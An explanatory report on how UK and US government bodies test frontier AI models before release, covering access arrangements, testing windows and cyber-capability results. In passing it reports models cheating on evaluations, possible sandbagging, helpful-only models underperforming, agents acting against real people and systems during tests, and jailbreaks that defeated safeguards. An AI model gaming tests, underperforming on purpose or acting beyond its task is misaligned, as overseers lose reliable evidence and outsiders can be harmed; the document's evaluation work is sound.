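# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: what it covers and what it can establish

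## Which government bodies test AI models, and how the work began

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems, in many cases before the public can use them. Two bodies do most of this work. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The other is a smaller centre in the US Department of Commerce, which has had three names since 2023 and is now called CAISSI. Both depend on developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to cooperate. Their staff look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and report their findings to the developer and to their own government.

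### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level changes, testers have to estimate which new models will reach it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says the institute picks systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. One rough guide is the amount of computing power used in training, since models trained with more tend to be more capable. The paper acknowledges that this approach could miss a risky system.

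A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Before launch, the developer runs its own tests, adds protections around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and decides whether to go ahead. Most large developers have their own policy for this decision, called a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities call for which precautions. They usually release the model with a system card, a safety report on their test results.

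A government's pre-deployment test has to fit into this period, when the developer is often still changing the model. Outside testers may therefore evaluate one checkpoint, while the public later gets another with different safeguards.

### Why a government would run its own test

The most obvious reason for government testing is conflict of interest, since a company that has spent heavily on a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to sell. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

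UK AISI gives further reasons for government testing. Outside testers may find weaknesses that the developer missed and can then repair. Repeated tests also show a government how fast abilities are growing, which it needs to know whatever happens to any one launch. State testers can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hostile groups. This advantage seems the hardest for anyone else to replace, because even a skilled, independent private firm will not normally know what an intelligence agency knows about how an attack would unfold.

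The institute has no regulatory power, so its test is not a licence. It wrote in the same 2024 document that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. According to the New York Times report, its researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models.

### What a test can ask

Testers can put three quite different questions to a model, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

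A capability evaluation measures the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers might give the model a hacking exercise or ask it to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. Refusals interfere with the measurement because they can hide what the model is able to do.

A safeguard test measures whether a model's refusals and other protections against misuse hold. The New York Times reporter watched four of the UK institute's experts ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax. The chatbot declined. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. A capability evaluation alone would have shown that the model contained the information, but not how much work it took to extract it.

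A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when more than one course of action is open to it, for example whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would make a task easier. A model can take actions that nobody asked for even when no malicious user is involved, and even if it is very capable and well guarded against criminals.

The methods vary widely in the resources they need. In an automated evaluation, software gives the model many questions or tasks and grades the results. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model or break its protections. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model. In 2024 UK AISI described a plan for combining these methods when time is short. Automated tests would come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggested a relevant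 rise in ability, staff would spend another week or two on manual testing. A large jump would lead to several weeks of deeper study, with full expert red teaming and possibly volunteers.

If the simpler test misses something, it never triggers the more intensive one, which is the scheme's obvious weakness. The institute listed this as an open scientific question and called the whole scheme an ideal it had not yet reached.

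### From Bletchley Park to the first agreements

The UK work grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told the New York Times that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. A government team was at work by that summer. In November 2023, Sunak hosted world leaders and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where he announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The US government announced an institute of the same name that week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards.

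The UK started first. UK AISI was testing models before release by February 2024, according to its dated list of publications, and had by then hired 23 researchers in about four months. At the beginning of April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff. The US institute still needed its own access to models. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary wiki page, dates the institute's first formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. Those agreements were voluntary, as are the ones that succeeded them.

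### The first two published tests

Two joint reports followed before the end of the year. The first, on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assessed the model's biology, cyber-attack, and software and AI development skills, as well as its safeguards, and compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The US testers used publicly known attacks, which got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

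The second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December 2024. It covered biology, cyber-attack skills, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All were already public, so the comparison could give some idea of what o1 would add to existing tools.

Each institute ran its own tests. For the cyber tasks, they turned the model into an agent by using software that let it act in a series of steps. The software sent the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. It then took a command from the model's reply, ran it on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and repeated the process. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions, each solved by finding a hidden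 piece of text. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 100 messages per attempt. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones it had developed itself, and asked experts to grade their difficulty.

| Cyber test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US: Cybench, average over single attempts | 35% | 30% |
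| UK: "technical non-expert" tasks, solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, solved at least once in ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

o1 came out ahead on the American set, and behind or level on these two levels of the British one. Its lead on the American set was only four puzzles, since 45% against 35% on 40 puzzles means 18 solved against 14. The institutes estimated their uncertainty from the spread of results across tasks, and by their formula each of those two scores has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Both models faced the same puzzles, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a four-puzzle difference is still little evidence for ranking them. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility, noted by US AISI and UK AISI, that a different agent design might have changed the scores.

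Most of their other caveats suggest that the scores were too low. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff ran trial tasks, adjusted the prompts based on the results, and ran the full set. They then fixed what they could of the remaining faults and ran everything again. They thought a version better suited to tools might score higher, and that ordinary users with more time would find better techniques. They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The version they tested also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

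The institutes asked readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". OpenAI had the initial findings before it launched o1 on 5 December, but the public got the report thirteen days after the launch. The report on the upgraded Claude came out four weeks after that model's release.

### New names and changed missions

The UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name reflected a shift in focus towards crime and national security, but the research programme did not narrow. In 2024 the institute had four priorities: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Its current list still includes AI's influence on people's views, and adds alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how people can oversee systems that do not).

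The American change was larger. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It stayed inside NIST. In explaining the change, officials complained about "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security (CDO Magazine, *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The new centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government, and NIST (2025) described its purpose as testing and research to help in "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI.

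The centre took its third name, which heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in the autumn of 2026. The change almost certainly follows from an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA's rush to carry out the same order. The exact date of the centre's change is unclear, but it falls in the fortnight between the order and 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name. On 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the centre as "recently renamed".

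This time the change seems to be mostly in wording. The first tasks listed on the centre's page closely match those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its staff are to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. They are also to assess foreign adversaries' systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Testing before release has continued through both American renamings, but the same small office now also deals with trade policy and competition with China.

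### How large the two bodies are

UK AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, though The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Pay is a constraint, since staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

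The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article adds that the centre had no permanent director in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. The centre still makes some work public. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

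CAISI's output looks large for its budget. In May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Not all of these evaluations were pre-deployment tests. The agreements also cover work on models after release, and the centre has assessed Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, that anyone could already download.

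### Other countries and the international network

Outside these two countries, the body with the most formal authority is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The national institutes are more like research and standards bodies. Japan's institute writes guidance on evaluation and red teaming, and Singapore's, which is based at a university, develops testing methods. Korea's is part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Canada's funds and carries out safety research, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026. These bodies belong to an international network with the British and American ones, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It began as a network of AI safety institutes but has also dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network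 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises. In July 2025, UK AISI reported on an exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attack risks. Membership does not give a body early access to new models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from the public, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that received it for safety testing.

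## Arranging access to an unreleased model

A developer keeps an unreleased model on its own servers and decides who else may use it. Before a government institute can test the model, it and the developer have to agree which version the testers will get, which protections the developer will switch off, how long the work may take and who will see the results. These terms heavily affect what a test can find, and neither government has published much about them.

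### The American agreements

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre on 5 May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). None of the five agreements has a basis in statute, and none gives the government power to block a release, as The Next Web pointed out.

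CAISI described the terms only in outline. It said developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so they may be able to refuse in a particular case. Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce CAISI convenes.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is probably quite valuable because some of the most useful questions are secret. A weapons specialist can't type restricted knowledge into a company's ordinary interface, and without that knowledge it is harder to judge how much the model would help a capable state or terrorist group.

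The announcement gives no minimum testing time and doesn't specify which checkpoint a developer has to supply. The centre said the drafting was flexible so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI. That may be sensible, but it means outsiders can't check whether a developer has done what it agreed to.

### What the UK institute receives

Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that the UK was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Developers run closed models themselves and don't let others download them. Asked whether this access covered all of the companies' models, Narayan said he didn't know about the first generation, but that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the three companies'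 recent ones.

Narayan knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had obtained this kind of access through legislation. He thought the companies cooperate because the institute has become good at testing, and that any plan to compel them should be judged against the current arrangement, which already provides access. He didn't rule out a law, and he called the UK's ability to get hold of the models "very tenuous". The committee's chair had already mentioned that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

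The access proved tenuous. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic. Some weeks before the decision, AI agents had acted against real people and systems during the institute's tests, which it ran with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access on (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after that incident. A connection between the incident and the Mythos 5.1 decision is plausible, but Ticong reports no reason for the decision, and Anthropic had let the institute test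 the previous version even though it offered that version only to selected US organisations.

The UK's list of partners also differs from the American one. On 5 May 2026, the same day as the American agreements, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards. It had signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. xAI has an American agreement but wasn't among the three companies that Narayan named, and Meta was in neither group.

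### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from the interface that customers use to a full view of the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide it into three levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some ability to change the model, and white-box access gives testers full access to the internals. The differences matter most when a model fails a dangerous task, because testers then have to work out why it failed.

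At the lowest level of access, testers send ordinary queries to the model with all its protections in place. If it answers a dangerous question correctly, they know that it has the ability and that the protections failed. If it declines, they can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or would have answered had a separate filter not blocked it. If testers have only the public version, request limits may also stop them from collecting enough attempts for a reliable score.

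The next step is for the developer to remove the model's protections. It can switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. It can also supply a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that teaches it to refuse. With these protections removed, a failure is much better evidence that the model can't do the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without extra safeguards. In 410 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407. Testing Fable 5 alone would have mostly measured those safeguards and revealed very little about the underlying model's hacking ability.

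Even a helpful-only model may refuse tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic noticed that its own helpful-only model still showed some tendency to consider doing so on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

Access to the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works, helps with this problem. It can show whether the model tried and failed, misunderstood the task or decided not to try. It can also expose dangerous reasoning behind a harmless-looking answer.

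*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AISI, examines what models do when they try to pass a test by forbidden means. One part examines whether they reasoned about the forbidden action before taking it. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part because it could see what they did but didn't have full access to their reasoning. The study does quote the raw reasoning of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the restriction was evidently not permanent. Even with access, there may be no reasoning to read. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes out, and it rarely wrote any for the actions in question.

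All of this still counts as black-box access. Testers have a form of grey-box access if they can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. When a prompt fails, a better one might have worked. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting missed, so if the model still fails afterwards, that is a more reliable sign of its upper limit. Fine-tuning also shows what customers could do with the model if the developer allows them to fine-tune it.

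Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each successive word or word fragment. These help testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, testers who can only sample its answers need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it, because 1 − 0.9999ⁿ reaches 0.95 when n is about 30,000. With log-probabilities, they can feed in the dangerous answer and add up the values for its words to get the probability of the whole answer in one pass. This works only for the exact wording they check.

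White-box access gives testers the model's weights (the numbers set during training), or at least tools that can do much the same job. Testers can read the activations, which are the signals passing through the network as it runs, and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. They can then search systematically for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and look for a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger that they would be very unlikely to find by prompting. Charnock and colleagues say white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but that evidence comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried such access on a closed model.

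Developers have some reason to be careful about the access they give, because log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct part of the weights. But testers don't strictly need their own copy of the model. A developer can provide an interface that returns the internal signals while the weights stay on its servers, or it can invite the testers to work on site.

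### Combining access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine these depths of access with the information and time that testers get.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, the testers' own training objectives, full access to the filters |
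| Developer's own test results | Brief assertions about them | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Training data | Topics included and left out | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown of contents |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

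The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code doesn't specify what each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to the three standards and argue that developers can already provide AL2. They acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

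The information that developers give testers deserves more attention than it gets. If testers know which dangerous topics were in the training data, they can guess where to look. The developer's own transcripts can help them see whether a poor score reflected the model's limits or a badly run test. Testers often get much less than this. OpenAI once assured METR, a private testing organisation, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR had no way to check it.

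Actual arrangements don't match a single level. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both government institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of the design, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. Ticong also notes that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers internal security information and models from several stages of development. This access was something like AL2, but the institutes had far less time than AL1 calls for.

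Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, so the confidential terms may be more generous than their survey suggests, especially in the American agreements, which provide for classified work.

### How many days testers get

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 days, and some had given much less. External evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

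A week is very short for the UK institute, whose 2024 plan allowed up to two weeks for the automated tests alone. With less than a week, the institute would have had to cut the checking or start the expert work before it knew what to focus on. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks can run their existing tests and catch obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

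Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. With log-probabilities, for instance, testers need fewer samples to reach the same precision. Giving testers more to read doesn't help in the same way, because they can't read it all in a few days.

At the July hearing, Charlie Maynard, the MP questioning Narayan, said that the institute's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results from a "compressed testing window". Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute hadn't been able to evaluate the models, pointed to the results in the published system cards and offered the committee more detail. Neither man said how many days the testing window lasted. Their positions are compatible, because the institute produced substantial findings on Mythos 5 but could still have used more time.

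### The version tested and the version released

A longer test has an awkward side effect, because it gives the developer more time to change the model before launch.

In the system card for Mythos 5, most of Anthropic's own figures come from the final snapshot of the model, while the UK institute's cyber tests used "early checkpoints". The institute's published alignment tests also included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

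How much testers need the finished model depends on what they are trying to find out. If an early checkpoint can carry out an attack, the finished model very likely can too, but if it can't, the finished model may still have learned how. Developers also assume that results carry over from earlier versions. Anthropic, for example, ran its biology red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos 5 on an earlier helpful-only version. It didn't directly compare that version with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar". That assumption seems reasonable for knowledge of biology, but would be weaker for refusals and other behaviour, which a developer can change late in training.

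Safeguards can change later still, since engineers can adjust a filter without retraining the model. The US centre and the UK institute both ran cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's system card. The UK institute also tested the model's safeguards and found a jailbreak (a way of getting round them) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the protections. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

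Changes also continue after launch. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had revised it by 11 June because it had changed how one safeguard worked. That safeguard dealt with people using Fable 5 to build competing AI models, so it had little to do with hacking or weapons. But even a test of exactly what the public received at launch would have been out of date on that safeguard two days later.

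### Who may see the results

The UK institute shares what it learns with the developer, and also with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the US, the experts on the TRAINS taskforce come from several agencies.

The public may not learn that a test took place. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on which models it has received, because of commercial and security sensitivities. It aims to publish results where it can. By July, however, he had told the committee that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from three of the companies.

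Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a full record of a test may contain a working jailbreak or details about a pathogen, and testers who deal with several rival developers could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and logs of which files each tester opened. They also suggest restricting the most dangerous material to evaluators with strong security and removing sensitive details that aren't central to the findings. A government could take all these precautions and still name the models it had tested, and state how many days it had and which checkpoint it used.

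### Models that governments test only after release

The UK institute tests models both before and after release, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to Narayan's written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It can test models from developers without an agreement only after public release. These developers include the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

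In July 2026, the British and American bodies published a joint preliminary assessment of one of these models, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. That month, the UK institute also found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

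These late tests have some advantages. The testers have the weights, so they can fine-tune the model and inspect its internals without anyone's permission. They have no launch date to meet, and they test the same version that everyone else has. Governments therefore have the deepest access to models whose developers have made them no commitments. But they don't get the developer's private information about training, or the chance to have a problem fixed before release. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. Refusals also offer limited protection, because a user can fine-tune the model to remove them.

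Because of this gap, pre-deployment tests of closed models can also help predict what open models will be able to do. If an institute finds that a new closed model can break into a certain kind of network, it has some reason to expect the same ability in a freely available model four to seven months after the closed one comes out. Defenders would have roughly that long to prepare, plus whatever time the institute had with the model before launch. This estimate is rough at best, because it rests on two models and one field of ability, and the gap has been shrinking. Narayan similarly told MPs at the July hearing that British law doesn't reach the openly available Chinese models, so the country can't rely on assessing models and has to make its own systems harder to attack.

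## Testing for cyber-attack ability

Governments have published more results on cyber-attacks than on any other dangerous ability they test for. The UK institute has tracked this ability since 2023, and its tests have become too easy for models several times. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute began by questioning models in a chat, then gave them short hacking exercises, and later added simulated attacks on whole networks. It still uses the exercises to find out which skills a model has, and the simulated networks to find out whether the model can combine them in a long operation.

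### Short tasks with a hidden flag

In a short task, the model gets a small, self-contained computer system with a weakness. It has to find a hidden piece of text, called a "flag", which it should be able to reach only by exploiting that weakness. The Cybench puzzles that the American testers gave o1 work this way. Short tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and attacks on websites.

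The flag makes grading easy because a program can check whether the model has submitted the right text. Nobody has to judge the quality of an answer, as they would with a laboratory procedure. But a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it, and AISI has found some cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The institute sorts the tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels and gives the number of tasks at each in a 70-task set that the institute uses to compare new models with old ones.

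| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks in the 70-task set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The full suite is larger, with 95 tasks when the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and 96 by July. The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

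A model now usually gets five attempts at each task. In the Mythos Preview tests, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two upper ones. The developer's cyber filters were off and the model had internet access, which AISI described as standard in its cyber testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

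The score is the average success rate over all attempts. This is stricter than the measure the British testers used for o1, which counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that solves a task once in ten tries gets full credit under the old measure but only 10% under the new one, so readers can't measure progress by comparing o1's 46% on apprentice tasks with a newer average.

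### How fast the scores rose

Progress is easy to see within a single measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the best models solved apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from the public, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

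GPT-5.5 scored about as well within weeks. Digital Watch relayed these average pass rates from the institute's report on that model:

| Model | Expert-level pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview's score is lower here than the 73% in its own report. The reason is unclear, though the institute may have changed some of the tasks or repeated the runs. The difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over it.

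GPT-5.5's lead is probably only a few successful attempts. All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts, which would mean 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. The gap between these two models and the other two is at least 17 attempts, and it deserves more attention than the order of the top two. The two leaders also come from different companies, and the institute concluded that the jump it had seen in Mythos Preview wasn't limited to one family of models.

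### From task length to a trend

Pass rates are less useful for tracking progress over several years, because they have little room to rise once a model solves nearly every task. The institute therefore also uses a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can handle.

Length here means the time a human expert would need. A model may be far quicker. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that the institute thought could take an expert about 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The institute then uses a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

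For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. The figure applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps results comparable between models but understates what all of them can do.

The institute estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. The curve's steepness gives the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

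In November 2025 the institute put the doubling time at eight months, and in February 2026 it put it at 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about an hour and a half at the second.

The acceleration may well date from late 2024, and it probably didn't happen in the three months between the two estimates. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The eight-month estimate, which the institute published in December 2025 and described as an upper bound, goes back to early 2023, so it would average the slower years with the faster ones.

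Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, though exactly how far is unknown. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the cap. To locate a model's 80% point, testers need tasks that it often fails, and the institute had almost none left, so its published estimates for the two models have very wide upper error margins.

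The doubling times are rough for other reasons too. The institute has few human timings for the six longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. The curve is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them changes the estimate from 4.7 months to no less than 4.1 and no more than 5.0. The best independent support for the fast growth comes from METR, which measures horizons on software tasks. The institute used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. METR uses different tasks and a somewhat different selection of models, so the fast growth seems unlikely to be specific to the British tasks.

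The institute didn't know whether the two new models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warned against using the curve as a forecast. I would add that a longer horizon on separate puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that a model can carry out a long attack.

### The Last Ones

A real attack can involve dozens of steps on many computers, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with weaknesses in them.

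"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through it. The model starts with access to the network and must take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps, which the designers grouped into nine milestones. The model works in a loop much like the one in the o1 tests, with common security tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It can't process such a long record all at once, so the software condenses the earlier parts along the way.

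Testers report the average number of steps a model reaches on this range and how many of its attempts reach the end. The average alone doesn't show how much the attempts differ. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts in April 2026, but three of those were complete runs, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and never finished.

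Full completions are probably the better measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one success. If a model completes the attack in 30% of attempts and each attempt is independent, five attempts give it an 83% chance of finishing at least once. The cost would deter few attackers. In July 2026 the institute put the price of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and little more than $1 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model completed much less of the attack. But on a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and cause the next one to fail.

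For models that never finish, the average still shows how close they come, but not why they stop. A model may lack the skill for a particular step or lose track of a long plan, and the step count doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Results on the ranges

In December 2025, the institute reported that models were still struggling with this kind of test. It had tested them separately on each of the first three flags in a nine-flag range. They were getting better at the easiest flag, but success rates on the other two remained low. Four months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

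The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the range in six out of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier checkpoint. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in three out of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the success on Cooling Tower makes it unlikely that the whole change was luck.

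Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The earlier checkpoint failed after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network. Its failure is therefore very weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment, though readers would naturally assume it showed that.

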